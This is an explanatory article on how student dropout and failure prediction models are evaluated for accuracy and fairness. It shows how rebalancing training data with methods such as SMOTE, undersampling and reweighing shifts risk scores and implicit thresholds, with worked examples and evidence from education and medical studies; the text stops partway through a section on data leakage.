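# Accuracy and Fairness in Student Outcome Models Trained on Artificially Balanced Data

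## How student outcomes are predicted and how accuracy and fairness are measured

A student outcome model estimates how likely a student is to fail a course, drop out or miss a target grade. Schools and universities use such models in early-warning systems so that staff can step in in time. The models learn from the records of earlier students whose results are known. Failure is often uncommon in those records, and there may also be few students from some ethnic groups, from poor families or with disabilities. Many developers therefore balance the data artificially before training by copying, inventing, deleting or reweighting records until the rare kind counts for as much as the common kind. Whether a model trained on balanced data predicts better, and for which students, depends on how prediction quality is measured, and common measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

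### From student records to a flag

The simplest early-warning systems use attendance, behaviour and coursework, which 2007 pilot studies in Chicago and Philadelphia identified as signs that a pupil might drop out. American schools adopted the idea quickly, and by the 2014–15 school year 52% of respondents to a federal survey had some version of an early-warning system, according to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). Later systems use many more inputs. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used over 40, including race, family income, state test scores and school size. Colleges have added activity on the online learning platform and, according to *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024), e-book logs and wifi connections. In Finland, *Machine learning predicts upper secondary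 education dropout* (Psyridou, Prezja and colleagues, 2024) used 311 variables collected from kindergarten to Grade 9, including reading fluency, bullying, smoking and parents' education.

Much of the research relies on one public dataset, the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD), described in *Open University Learning Analytics dataset* (Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal, 2017). It covers 32,593 students in 22 runs of distance-learning courses in Britain in 2013 and 2014, with assessment marks and 10.7 million daily summaries of clicks. Fairness researchers favour it because it also records each student's gender, age band, region, earlier education, declared disability and neighbourhood deprivation level.

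The data available to a model depend on when it makes its prediction. In *Balancing Act*, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) trained models at three points in a college-level statistics course at Indiana high schools: with background information only, after the first review assignment, and after the second. Early predictions rely on background information, including race and income, because there is little other data yet. Once weekly activity data are available, they tend to matter more. In *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics*, da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026) found on OULAD that the timing and amount of students' activity carried most of the predictive signal in every type of model they tried.

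A fair test of a week-five prediction must also use only the information staff would have had in week five. OULAD includes the day each student unregistered. A model with access to that column would predict withdrawal very accurately in testing but would be useless in practice, because staff wouldn't have that information yet. Researchers call this problem leakage. It occurs when information that should be unavailable during training, such as anything from the test records, gets into the model and inflates its measured accuracy.

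The model outputs a score, usually a probability, and a threshold turns that score into a label. DEWS scores estimated the chance that a pupil would graduate on time, so a low score meant high risk. Wisconsin's education department set its threshold at 0.785, with a margin of about 0.03 on either side. Pupils below roughly 0.755 were classed as high risk, those above roughly 0.815 as low risk, and the rest as moderate risk. About 11% of pupils a year were classed as high risk. Twice a year, schools received a list of names marked green, yellow or red, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

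Someone has to choose a model's threshold, weighing missed cases against false alarms, as Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) emphasize in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*. The Wisconsin department chose 0.785 to keep the numbers in its three categories balanced.

Developers also have to choose what "at risk" means. Cheng and colleagues defined it as an exam score below 3 out of 5, because colleges typically require a 3 for credit. *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors* (2026) sets the cut-off at a German grade of 3.3, above the pass mark, because students who barely pass could also use help. With that cut-off, 51% of the students counted as at risk. The share of a group who actually have the outcome is its base rate, and developers can change it substantially by moving the cut-off.

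### Why developers rebalance

The dropout rate in Finnish upper secondary school is 3.6% on the academic track and 13.3% on the vocational track. A model that predicted no dropouts on the academic track would be right 96.4% of the time, so an algorithm designed only to minimize errors can do well while missing the students it is meant to find. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (2025) states this problem formally and gives the usual remedy, which is to judge the model by the average of its error rates on the rare and common classes, so that both count equally however rare one is.

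Class balancing makes each outcome appear equally often in the training data. Developers can add records of the rarer outcome (oversampling) or drop records of the more common one (undersampling). Psyridou and colleagues undersampled. *Predicting Student Dropout Risk With A Dual-Modal Abrupt Behavioral Changes Approach* (2025), which draws on school records from Hong Kong, uses SMOTE, an oversampling method that creates artificial records of at-risk students with values between those of real ones.

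The second shortage is of students from particular groups. Protected groups are sets of students who share a trait such as race, sex, disability or low income, and whose predictions one wants to compare. Of the 215 students whom Cheng and colleagues studied, 11.6%, or about 25, were neither White nor Asian. A model can learn little from so few students about what distinguishes those who struggle from those who thrive. Group balancing makes each protected group appear equally often in training, but it can leave the mix of outcomes as uneven as before. Another method, reweighing, weights records so that group and outcome become statistically independent.

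In some datasets, many students fail or drop out. *Utilizing grid search cross-validation with adaptive boosting* reports that 31% of students in OULAD withdrew and 22% failed, so more than half did not pass. In the student dropout data that *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) examines, 32% of students drop out, 50% graduate and 18% are still enrolled. Oversampling there adds examples of both rare outcomes and rare subgroups.

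### Counting right and wrong predictions

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 1,000 students each. At-risk students are those who will fail, and flagged students are those the model predicts will fail. The base rate of at-risk students is 10% in A and 30% in B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged (true positives, TP) | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| At risk but missed (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 120 | 160 |
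| Not at risk but flagged (false positives, FP) | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not at risk and not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 840 | 520 | 1,360 |

Group balancing would not change these data because the groups are already the same size, but class balancing would, since only 400 of the 2,000 students are at risk. All the usual measures of accuracy are calculated from the four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Both |
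|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all students | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all students | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 6.7% | 25.7% | 15% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × (recall + 1 − false alarm rate) | 76.7% | 67.1% | 72.5% |

Recall is the share of at-risk students whom the model flags. The false alarm rate is the share of students not at risk whom it flags, and precision is the share of flagged students who are at risk. A tutor working from a list of flagged students cares about precision because it measures what share of them need help, while a parent whose child is failing cares about recall because a model with low recall is more likely to miss the child.

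Accuracy, the measure most people would try first, is nearly useless here because it doesn't distinguish the model from flagging nobody. The model is right about 80% of students, and flagging nobody is also right about 80%, the 1,600 who are not at risk. Balanced accuracy does distinguish them, giving the model 72.5% and flagging nobody 50%, the same as chance. With 400 students at risk and 1,600 not, balanced accuracy counts one missed student as much as four false alarms. Within group A alone, the ratio is nine to one. These ratios follow from the base rates rather than from any educational judgment.

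A model is calibrated if the outcome occurs about as often as its scores predict, so that about 20% of the students given a 20% risk have the outcome. Suppose the model in the example gives a score of 50% to every student it flags and 10.5% to everyone else. It is calibrated over all 2,000 students, because 240 of the 480 flagged students and 160 of the 1,520 unflagged students are at risk. But it is not calibrated within either group, because the true risk among unflagged students is 4.5% in A (40 of 880) and 18.8% in B (120 of 640). The 10.5% score therefore overstates the risk for unflagged students in A and understates it for those in B.

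Perdomo and colleagues found that DEWS scores consistently understated the chances of graduating for all pupils, and so overstated risk. They call the error benign, because pupils with higher scores did graduate more often and schools were supposed to work down a ranked list. That is reasonable for ranking, but a counsellor who read a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of graduating would have underestimated the pupil's chances. Da Silva and colleagues argue that scores must match observed frequencies if institutions use them to allocate support.

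### Measuring differences between groups

Borchers and Baker (2024) note in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* that researchers in this field most often study fairness by computing one measure for each group and comparing the results. Four such comparisons are common, and Cheng and colleagues give formulas for all of them, with "flagged" as the positive prediction. Vertical bars denote absolute values, so the sign of the difference does not matter.

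| Gap | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | \|share flagged in A − share flagged in B\| | 24 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | \|recall in A − recall in B\| | 0 |
| Average odds gap | ½ × (\|difference in recall\| + \|difference in false alarm rate\|) | 9.5 points |
| Predictive parity gap | \|precision in A − precision in B\| | 0 |

The model is perfectly fair on two of the four measures, but among students who are doing fine, those in B are almost four times as likely to be flagged as those in A. Cheng and colleagues treat a gap below 0.20 as acceptable on every measure, and by that rule the example fails only on demographic parity. The average odds gap is well below 0.20 only because it averages a 19-point difference in false alarms with a difference of zero in recall. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the larger of the two differences instead, here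 19 points. The measures give different results because the base rates differ, and no adjustment of the model can bring all of them to zero at once except in special cases.

Statisticians sort these ideas into three categories, which *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) applies to college admissions in Denmark. Independence means that predictions are unrelated to group, as in demographic parity. Separation means that predictions are unrelated to group among students with the same true outcome, so recall and false alarm rates must both match across groups. Sufficiency means that students with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. The example has no predictive parity gap but still fails sufficiency, because unflagged students in B are four times as likely to be at risk as unflagged students in A.

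All of these numbers also depend on which outcome the researcher calls positive. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) treats "pass" as positive in a made-up class of 46 women and 54 men, with ten of each failing. The equal opportunity gap of 2.5 points therefore compares students who pass, and is a difference in false alarm rates when "flagged" is positive. The model catches six of the ten failing women and five of the ten failing men, so with "flagged" as positive, the equal opportunity gap is 10 points. The predictive parity gap rises from 0.5 to 14.5 points. The paper also miscalculates the demographic parity gap as 3.2 points by comparing the shares who actually passed. Its own formula uses the shares predicted to pass, which differ by 1.4 points. An Inside Higher Ed article also treats the good outcome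 as positive, using "false negative" for a student who is predicted to fail but goes on to graduate, which is a false alarm in the terms used here.

A model can also have small gaps between groups because it makes the same prediction for every student. If the model in the example flagged nobody, the first three gaps would be zero and precision would be undefined. Le Quy and colleagues found a similar result in experiments on 20,798 American law students, about eight of whom passed the bar exam for each one who failed. AdaFair, a training method designed for fairness, had an accuracy of 89%, no demographic parity gap and no gap in either error rate, and they rank it best on the fairness measures. However, its balanced accuracy was 0.5, and predicting that every student passes would give the same results.

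### All thresholds at once: ROC curves, AUC and ABROCA

The measures so far apply at a single threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold, with recall on the vertical axis and the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis. Lowering the threshold flags the students of one group in order, from the highest risk score to the lowest. Each newly flagged student moves the curve up if they are truly at risk and to the right if they are not. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, with nobody flagged, and ends in the top right, with everybody flagged. A good model's curve climbs steeply at first because the at-risk students are near the top of its ranking. Random scores produce a curve close to the diagonal.

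The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen at-risk student has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who is not at risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. DEWS reached 0.80. The Finnish models averaged 0.61 with data up to Grade 6 and 0.65 with data up to Grade 9, so they ranked the wrong student higher in more than a third of such pairs. AUC does not depend on the base rate or on whether passing or failing is coded as positive. It does not indicate where to set the threshold or how many false alarms a school will get at that threshold.

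Subtracting one group's AUC from another's can hide differences in accuracy, as Gardner and colleagues point out, because the two ROC curves may cross. If a model ranks men better near the top of the list and women better further down, the two differences offset each other. Gardner and colleagues propose ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, which measures the whole area between the two groups' curves, whichever is higher.

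ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

Here ROC_A(x) is the recall in group A at the point where its false alarm rate is x. In the two-score example, each curve consists of two straight lines that meet at the single available threshold. At that threshold, recall is 60% for both groups, and the false alarm rate is 6.7% for A and 25.7% for B. The area under the curve is 0.767 for A and 0.671 for B. A's curve lies above B's throughout, so ABROCA is the difference between the areas, 0.095. In real data from one online business course that Gardner and colleagues analysed, the curves for men and women met at four points, and ABROCA was 0.043.

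ABROCA compares the groups at equal false alarm rates, but a school that applies one threshold to everybody will usually get unequal ones. Adding ten points to the risk score of every student in B leaves B's curve unchanged, because the order of students within B stays the same. ABROCA therefore doesn't change either, even though many more students in B now cross the threshold. It measures whether the model ranks students equally well inside each group, so a school still needs the recall and false alarm rates at its own threshold to learn how flags will be distributed across the groups. Because ABROCA cannot go below zero, chance also pushes it upwards in small samples, as Borchers and Baker showed by simulation.

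### What a flag brings

None of these measures settles which error is worse. That depends on what happens to a student after the flag.

Ideally, a flag leads to help. In an example on the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* page, a school responds to a high-risk pupil's low attendance by arranging something proven to raise it. Missing a student is then the serious error, because that student gets no help, so Cheng and colleagues put reducing missed cases ahead of overall accuracy. False alarms matter too, since half of the 480 places in the tutoring example would go to students who would have managed without them. Cheng and colleagues add that needless flags can burden a group with material it does not need and subject it to excessive surveillance. Gardner and colleagues hold that a dropout prediction is in itself neither good nor bad for the student, unlike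 a prediction of default that leads a bank to refuse a loan.

Being flagged by a model can harm a student. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a formula that scored Dutch students for the risk of improper use of a college grant. It added one factor for age and distance from the parents' home to another for age, then multiplied the sum by a factor for type of education, which was 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels and 1.0 for higher professional education. Students with high scores came under suspicion. In admissions, an applicant can be rejected because a model predicts that they will not finish.

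If flagged students are turned away instead of tutored, the model's false alarms harm the 60 students in group A and 180 in group B who were flagged but would have succeeded. The relevant measure is then the false alarm rate, which is 6.7% for A and 25.7% for B. Equal recall, which looked reassuring under tutoring, means only that the model turns away the same share of each group's students who would have failed. Group B's larger share of flags, which meant three times as much help under tutoring, now means three times as many refusals. A low threshold for flagging makes sense when help is cheap and harmless, and a high one when a flag does damage.

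It is often unclear which kind of error does more harm. Wisconsin's schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a DEWS score, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), and nobody systematically collected data on what they did in response. A red mark could have led to a tutor, lower expectations or nothing, and without those data one cannot tell which kind of error harmed the state's pupils more.

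## What rebalancing does to a model's scores

A school that considers one kind of error worse than the other can move the threshold accordingly. Balancing the training data has a similar but less noticeable effect. It raises the scores of students who resemble the rarer class, so a threshold of 0.5 flags more of them. With the simplest balancing methods, the size of the increase should depend only on the base rate, and a developer can reverse it with one line of arithmetic.

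### How the methods work

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 students in the training data failed. Random undersampling keeps those 100 and a random 100 of the 900 who passed. All the remaining records are real, but the model learns from only a fifth of the students. Random oversampling keeps everyone and copies the records of failing students at random until there are 900, about nine for each student who failed. Weighting achieves the same balance without copies by counting each error on a failing student nine times during training.

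Copies can mislead a flexible model. A decision tree, for example, sorts students with a series of yes-or-no questions about attendance, marks and so on until it has small boxes of similar students. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, explain that a tree can draw a tight box around a pile of identical records. It then recognizes particular students who failed, which is of little use for next year's intake. Their method, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, invents new records instead:

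1. Pick a record of the rarer class, such as a student who failed.
2. Find the five most similar students who also failed, and choose one of them at random.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Place a new record that fraction of the way from the original student to the chosen neighbour, and label it as a fail.

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

If the original student x_i has 40% attendance and a coursework mark of 30, the neighbour x_j has 60% and 50, and λ is 0.25, the invented student has 45% attendance and a mark of 35. Such students fill the gaps between real ones, which makes the tree's boxes larger. But nobody knows whether a student with those numbers would have failed, and if most real students like that passed, SMOTE has added false examples.

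Interpolation makes no sense for categories, and much of what OULAD records about students' backgrounds is categorical. Halfway between region 2 and region 8 is region 5, which may be at the other end of the country. Chawla and colleagues propose a variant, SMOTE-NC, which gives the invented record whichever category is most common among the neighbours. It also adds a fixed penalty to the distance between two records for every category in which they differ. On the one dataset they tried, of American adults' incomes, it did worse than plain undersampling. Dropping the categorical features didn't help, so they suspected that the numerical features varied too much for interpolation to work.

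The majority vote can leave small groups underrepresented. If a tenth of failing students have a declared disability and are scattered among the others, hardly any of the invented students will have one. Oversampling would then reduce disabled students' share of the at-risk records.

ADASYN uses the same interpolation but creates more synthetic records around failing students who have more passing students among their nearest neighbours. If four of a failing student's five nearest neighbours passed, ADASYN creates four times as many records as it would if only one had passed. This concentrates training on hard cases near the border between passing and failing. It also gives the most weight to students whose records looked fine but who failed for reasons absent from the data, such as an illness in exam week.

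A Tomek link is a pair of students with opposite outcomes who are each other's nearest neighbour. The Tomek links method removes the student in the more common class from each pair. This clears the border between the classes but usually leaves their sizes far from equal, so developers often combine it with SMOTE. *Leveraging Class Balancing Techniques to Alleviate Algorithmic Bias for Predictive Tasks* (Sha, Raković and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 class balancing techniques, including versions of SMOTE that first sort records into clusters or create synthetic student records only near the border.

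The choice between versions of SMOTE seems to matter little. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reran nine of the simpler variants on 42 prediction tasks from outside education. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many trees, no variant's median AUC differed from plain SMOTE's by more than 0.002.

Reweighing makes group and outcome independent by giving every training record this weight:

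weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it really is. The weights for groups A and B in the earlier example are as follows.

| | Students | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, at risk | 100 | 2.00 | 200 |
| Group A, not at risk | 900 | 0.89 | 800 |
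| Group B, at risk | 300 | 0.67 | 200 |
| Group B, not at risk | 700 | 1.14 | 800 |

After reweighing, both groups have a base rate of 20%. Failure is as rare overall as before, so reweighing does not change the class imbalance.

### Balancing outcomes, groups or both

Papers on fairness often use "balanced" without saying what the developers made equal, though different choices have quite different effects. Class balancing in the example gives each at-risk student a weight of four, in both groups, so that the 400 at-risk students count as much as the 1,600 others. The base rate in the training data rises from 10% to 31% in A and from 30% to 63% in B. The difference between the groups therefore grows from 20 points to 32, even if the developer balanced the classes to make the groups look more alike.

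Group balancing does not change the base rate within each group. A group's weight is the total number of students divided by the number of groups and by the size of that group. With 1,800 students in one group and 200 in the other, the weights are 0.56 and 5. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, show that this weighting has the same training objective, on average, as copying student records until the groups are equal in size.

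Their simulations suggest that balancing should help when different factors predict the outcome in each group. In that case, weighting, copying and SMOTE all raised the smaller group's AUC. A model that uses one set of rules for both groups fits the larger one unless something gives the smaller one more weight. When the same factors predicted the outcome in both groups, balancing only added noise, because the larger group's data already contained everything the model needed to learn.

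The benefit was much less reliable on real records from outside education. Kumar and Rose predicted deaths in hospital among heart-failure patients, training on records from Boston and from Stanford and testing on later Stanford admissions. No balancing method consistently raised AUC within racial and ethnic groups. In one set of models with a threshold of 0.5, weighting and copying raised recall by up to three points for some groups, but the gain disappeared when the researchers tuned the thresholds for accuracy. Some random forests gained up to 15 points in precision or recall with tuned thresholds. Very small groups are part of the difficulty. The Boston data held 45 admissions of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients and 29,614 of White patients, so equal group sizes would require about 658 copies of each of those 45 admissions.

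Equal numbers of examples also don't make groups or classes equally easy to predict. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (Pukowski and Osmani, 2025) reports a recall of 95% for motorcycles and 51% for boys in a set of photographs with the same number of each subject.

A developer can also balance the outcomes within each group, so that half of A's training records and half of B's are at risk. This removes both the rarity of failure and the difference in base rates from the training data, but it also moves the two groups' scores by different amounts.

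### How far the scores move

The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9 and a 50% risk has odds of 1 to 1. Let π be the real base rate and π′ the base rate in the balanced training data. Random copying, random deletion and weighting by outcome change how many failing students there are but not what failing students are like. Their attendance, marks and clicks have the same distribution as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure for any given kind of student are therefore the real odds multiplied by a constant:

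k = [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

Raising the base rate from 10% to 50% raises the odds from 1/9 to 1, a factor of k = 9. A student with a true risk of p then gets the score s = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

| True risk | Score after balancing from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |

A student whose true risk is 10%, the average for the whole school, gets a score of 50%. A student with a 25% risk, who will probably pass, gets 75%. A threshold of 0.5 on these scores flags exactly the same students as a threshold of 0.10 on the original scores.

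To recover the true risks, a developer turns the formula round:

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

With k = 9, a score of 75% becomes 0.75 / (0.75 + 2.25), or 25%. The correction uses only the score and the base rates before and after balancing, so there is little excuse for showing a counsellor the inflated score.

Since every student's odds increase by the same factor, the ranking stays the same, and so do AUC and ABROCA. Recall and the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5 both rise. Balanced accuracy at that threshold usually rises too, which accounts for many reports of success. For a calibrated model, the threshold that gives the highest balanced accuracy is the base rate, which is 0.10 here. Balancing the classes and keeping a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to applying a threshold of 0.10 to the original model. Comparing balanced and unbalanced models at 0.5 therefore gives the balanced model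 a much better threshold for this metric, so the comparison can't show whether that model learned more.

The result assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit them. A linear model may fit a different line after balancing, which can improve or worsen its ranking of students. SMOTE also breaks the assumption that the distribution of failing students stays the same, because the synthetic students it adds are distributed differently from real ones, so the correction is at best approximate for SMOTE.

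### Thresholds that nobody chose

Balancing each group separately gives each its own k. Group A, with a base rate of 10%, has a k of 9, and group B, with a base rate of 30%, has a k of 7/3, or about 2.3. If the model can tell the groups apart, a student in A with a true risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, gets odds of 2.25 and a score of 69%. A student in B with the same true risk gets odds of 0.58 and a score of 37%. At a threshold of 50%, the school flags only the student in A.

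The threshold corresponds to a true risk of 10% in A and 30% in B. Other kinds of balancing produce different pairs of thresholds in the same example.

| Training data | Score at 20% true risk, A | Score at 20% true risk, B | True risk at which a score reaches 0.5, A | True risk at which a score reaches 0.5, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Class balancing | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
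| Reweighing | 36% | 13% | 31% | 63% |
| Outcomes balanced within each group | 69% | 37% | 10% | 30% |

Group balancing would leave the scores the same as in the first row if the model can distinguish the groups and fit each one well.

This can happen even when the inputs don't include group membership, because neighbourhood deprivation, home language or previous school may reveal much of it. If a student's record contains no information about group membership, the model blends the two groups, and both students in the example would get a score of about 57%. Most student records fall between these extremes, so the same procedure can produce large differences in threshold at one college and small ones at another.

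These thresholds make some fairness measures look better. Group B normally gets more flags because its base rate is higher, so a higher threshold for B reduces the demographic parity gap. A researcher who sees the gap shrink may conclude that the model has learned more about B, when the change comes from the school requiring stronger evidence of risk before flagging a student in B. B's students then receive less tutoring if flags lead to tutoring, or fewer rejections if flags lead to rejection.

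Different cut-offs for different groups may be defensible, and some researchers recommend them. But a college that set a cut-off of 10% for one ethnic group and 30% for another would expect questions, including legal ones. Balancing can produce the same cut-offs without anyone writing them down. Developers can find them by computing k for each group and remove them by applying the correction with each group's own k.

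### What happened with real records

The most thorough tests of these predictions come from outside education, mainly from medicine, where doctors rely on calibrated risks. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. They trained logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted risk factors, on the original data and on versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing, but all three balancing methods made the model greatly overstate the risk of cancer.

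The size of the error fits the formula. The base rate in the training data was 19.2%, so balancing should multiply the odds by about 4.2. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues' calibration results imply that the balanced models overstated the odds by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5.

In their study, the models trained on the original data found about 30% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the healthy women at a threshold of 0.5. Balancing raised the share of cancers found to around 70%, but the models then cleared only about three quarters of the healthy women. Lowering the original models' threshold to 0.192 gave much the same figures. In simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and base rate, the median AUC was never lower without balancing than with it.

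In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) ran simulations with six algorithms, including random forests and boosted trees, which are more flexible than logistic regression. Calibration was as good or better without balancing in all 18 scenarios, and adjusting the scores afterwards did not always correct the miscalibration that balancing caused.

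Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues then repeated the test in *Tipping the Balance* (2026), using ten real clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain those models with the classes balanced one to one and everything else unchanged. The median change in AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (0 or 1), worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

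Their individual results show where the formula holds and where it fails. The table converts their calibration figures into the factor by which each model overstated the odds. A factor of 1 means the odds were correct, and the formula predicts a factor of k.

| Outcome and model | Base rate | Predicted | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
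| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | 6.2 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | 24 | 1.2 | 31 | 26 | 6.1 |
| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | 21 | 1.1 | 24 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Undersampling changed the scores roughly as the formula predicts in all four models. Copying and SMOTE did the same in logistic regression, but they changed the average score much less in the boosted-tree model of deaths. A likely reason is that trees can draw the tight boxes that Chawla and colleagues described, giving high scores to the copied patients and their closest neighbours while leaving everyone else's scores low.

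That model's scores were also still too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and no single value of k can correct that. This helps explain why Carriero and colleagues could not always repair the scores. It also means a developer who oversamples and then applies the formula blindly may push a flexible model's scores too far down, so the correction needs checking against students the model has never seen.

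There were exceptions to the general result. Undersampling raised AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 in a random forest that predicted dangerously low blood sugar, where 1.85% of 3.7 million readings were positive, but the model's Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. SMOTE improved the Brier score of one model that predicted deaths from heart disease, but that model had overstated the odds by a factor of about 27 before any balancing. Andersen and colleagues tested only a one-to-one ratio and note that a milder one, such as one to four, might distort the scores less.

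Broader evidence is similar but less uniform. Intharah and colleagues searched medical publications for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Of the 14 they found, nine reported worse calibration with oversampling, four reported no harm and one reported mixed effects. They also ran their own comparison on 110 datasets from various fields. SMOTE beat no balancing in 83.5% of the pairings of dataset and algorithm on a threshold-based measure similar to balanced accuracy, but in only 49.7% on AUC, which is about what chance would give.

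### Moving the threshold instead

The alternative is to train on the original data, check that the scores are calibrated and then choose the threshold. If a school would accept nine needless offers of tutoring to reach one student who needs it, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If it would accept only three, the threshold should be 0.25. Class balancing, like balanced accuracy, sets this ratio according to the base rate. A college that reduced its dropout rate from 20% to 10% and retrained its model would therefore go from accepting four needless offers per student reached to accepting nine, even if no one had chosen that change. A school with 50 tutoring places can instead offer them to the 50 students with the highest scores, and balancing then matters only if it changes the ranking.

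On a dataset of speech sounds, Chawla and colleagues found that SMOTE combined with undersampling gave a better ROC curve than moving the threshold of a single decision tree. The advantage is real, because a tree grown on unbalanced data may never have separated the rare cases from their neighbours, and no threshold can separate them later. But the comparison used only one dataset and an algorithm that stronger ones have largely replaced. Intharah and colleagues found that, with random forests and gradient boosting, a tuned threshold without any balancing beat SMOTE by about 0.04 on the threshold-based measure.

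Gittlin (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, went further and gave each group its own threshold. Gittlin compared this approach with SMOTE applied separately within each group, using data from outside education on credit-card defaults and income. For logistic regression on the credit data, balanced accuracy was 0.603 with no treatment, 0.650 with SMOTE and 0.687 with group-specific thresholds on the original data. Combining the two methods gave 0.663, lower than thresholds alone.

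With thresholds tuned for balanced accuracy, models trained on the original data did better than those trained on the SMOTE data in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and algorithm. Gittlin concludes that the two methods are largely redundant. The odds calculation gives reason to expect this, since balancing within groups already moves each group's threshold.

The results do not establish that separate thresholds are better than a common one. Gittlin compares them with models at the default threshold and doesn't report results for a common tuned threshold, so much of the gain may come from moving away from 0.5. Separate thresholds also didn't always help the group with the lowest balanced accuracy. On the income data, SMOTE alone worked better for that group than separate thresholds did with two of the strongest algorithms. Gittlin also didn't measure calibration, which SMOTE is most likely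 to damage.

### When balancing can help

The odds calculation applies to a model that has learned all it can from the data. Real training can fall short of that, in which case balancing may improve the ranking as well as the threshold. Simple algorithms gain the most. In Kovács's 2019 benchmark, reviewed by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE raised the average AUC over 104 datasets from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest gap. A shifted threshold cannot explain these large differences. The benchmark did not include random forests or gradient boosting, for which later comparisons mostly find no gain.

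Very rare outcomes can make training unstable. A neural network is usually updated after each small batch of records. At the 3.6% dropout rate of the Finnish academic track, about 31% of random batches of 32 pupils would contain no dropouts, so many updates would be based only on graduates. Batches with equal numbers of dropouts and graduates make the updates steadier. Undersampling also reduces the computation needed to train on very large datasets, and with millions of records, discarding most of the common class may do little harm. In either case, the developer can restore the scores afterwards and keep any improvement in ranking.

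Some evidence suggests that rebalancing also helps when a model predicts more than two outcomes, such as dropping out, staying enrolled and graduating. In a 2026 benchmark of more than 40 methods, also reviewed by Intharah and colleagues, Liu and Luo found balancing more competitive on such tasks than on two-outcome ones, though no method was best throughout. Even with strong algorithms and two outcomes, the average can hide differences between datasets. When Intharah and colleagues judged gradient boosting by how much precision it kept as recall rose, SMOTE was clearly ahead on 10 of 30 dataset families and clearly behind on 5.

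So a developer can reasonably try balancing, provided they compare the result with a strong model trained on the original data, using a threshold tuned for the same purpose. Balancing looks less promising for the newest general-purpose models. Of the models Intharah and colleagues tested, TabPFN, which is trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, ranked cases best, and SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017.

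### Copying records before splitting the data

All of this assumes that the model is tested on students it wasn't trained on, and balancing makes it easy to break that assumption. Suppose a developer copies each failing student's record until there are nine of each, then sets aside a random fifth of the data for testing. Almost every failing record in the test set will have an identical copy in the training set. A model that has memorized its training data will classify these records correctly, so its recall will appear excellent. Its recall will fall on next year's students, whose records aren't in the training data.

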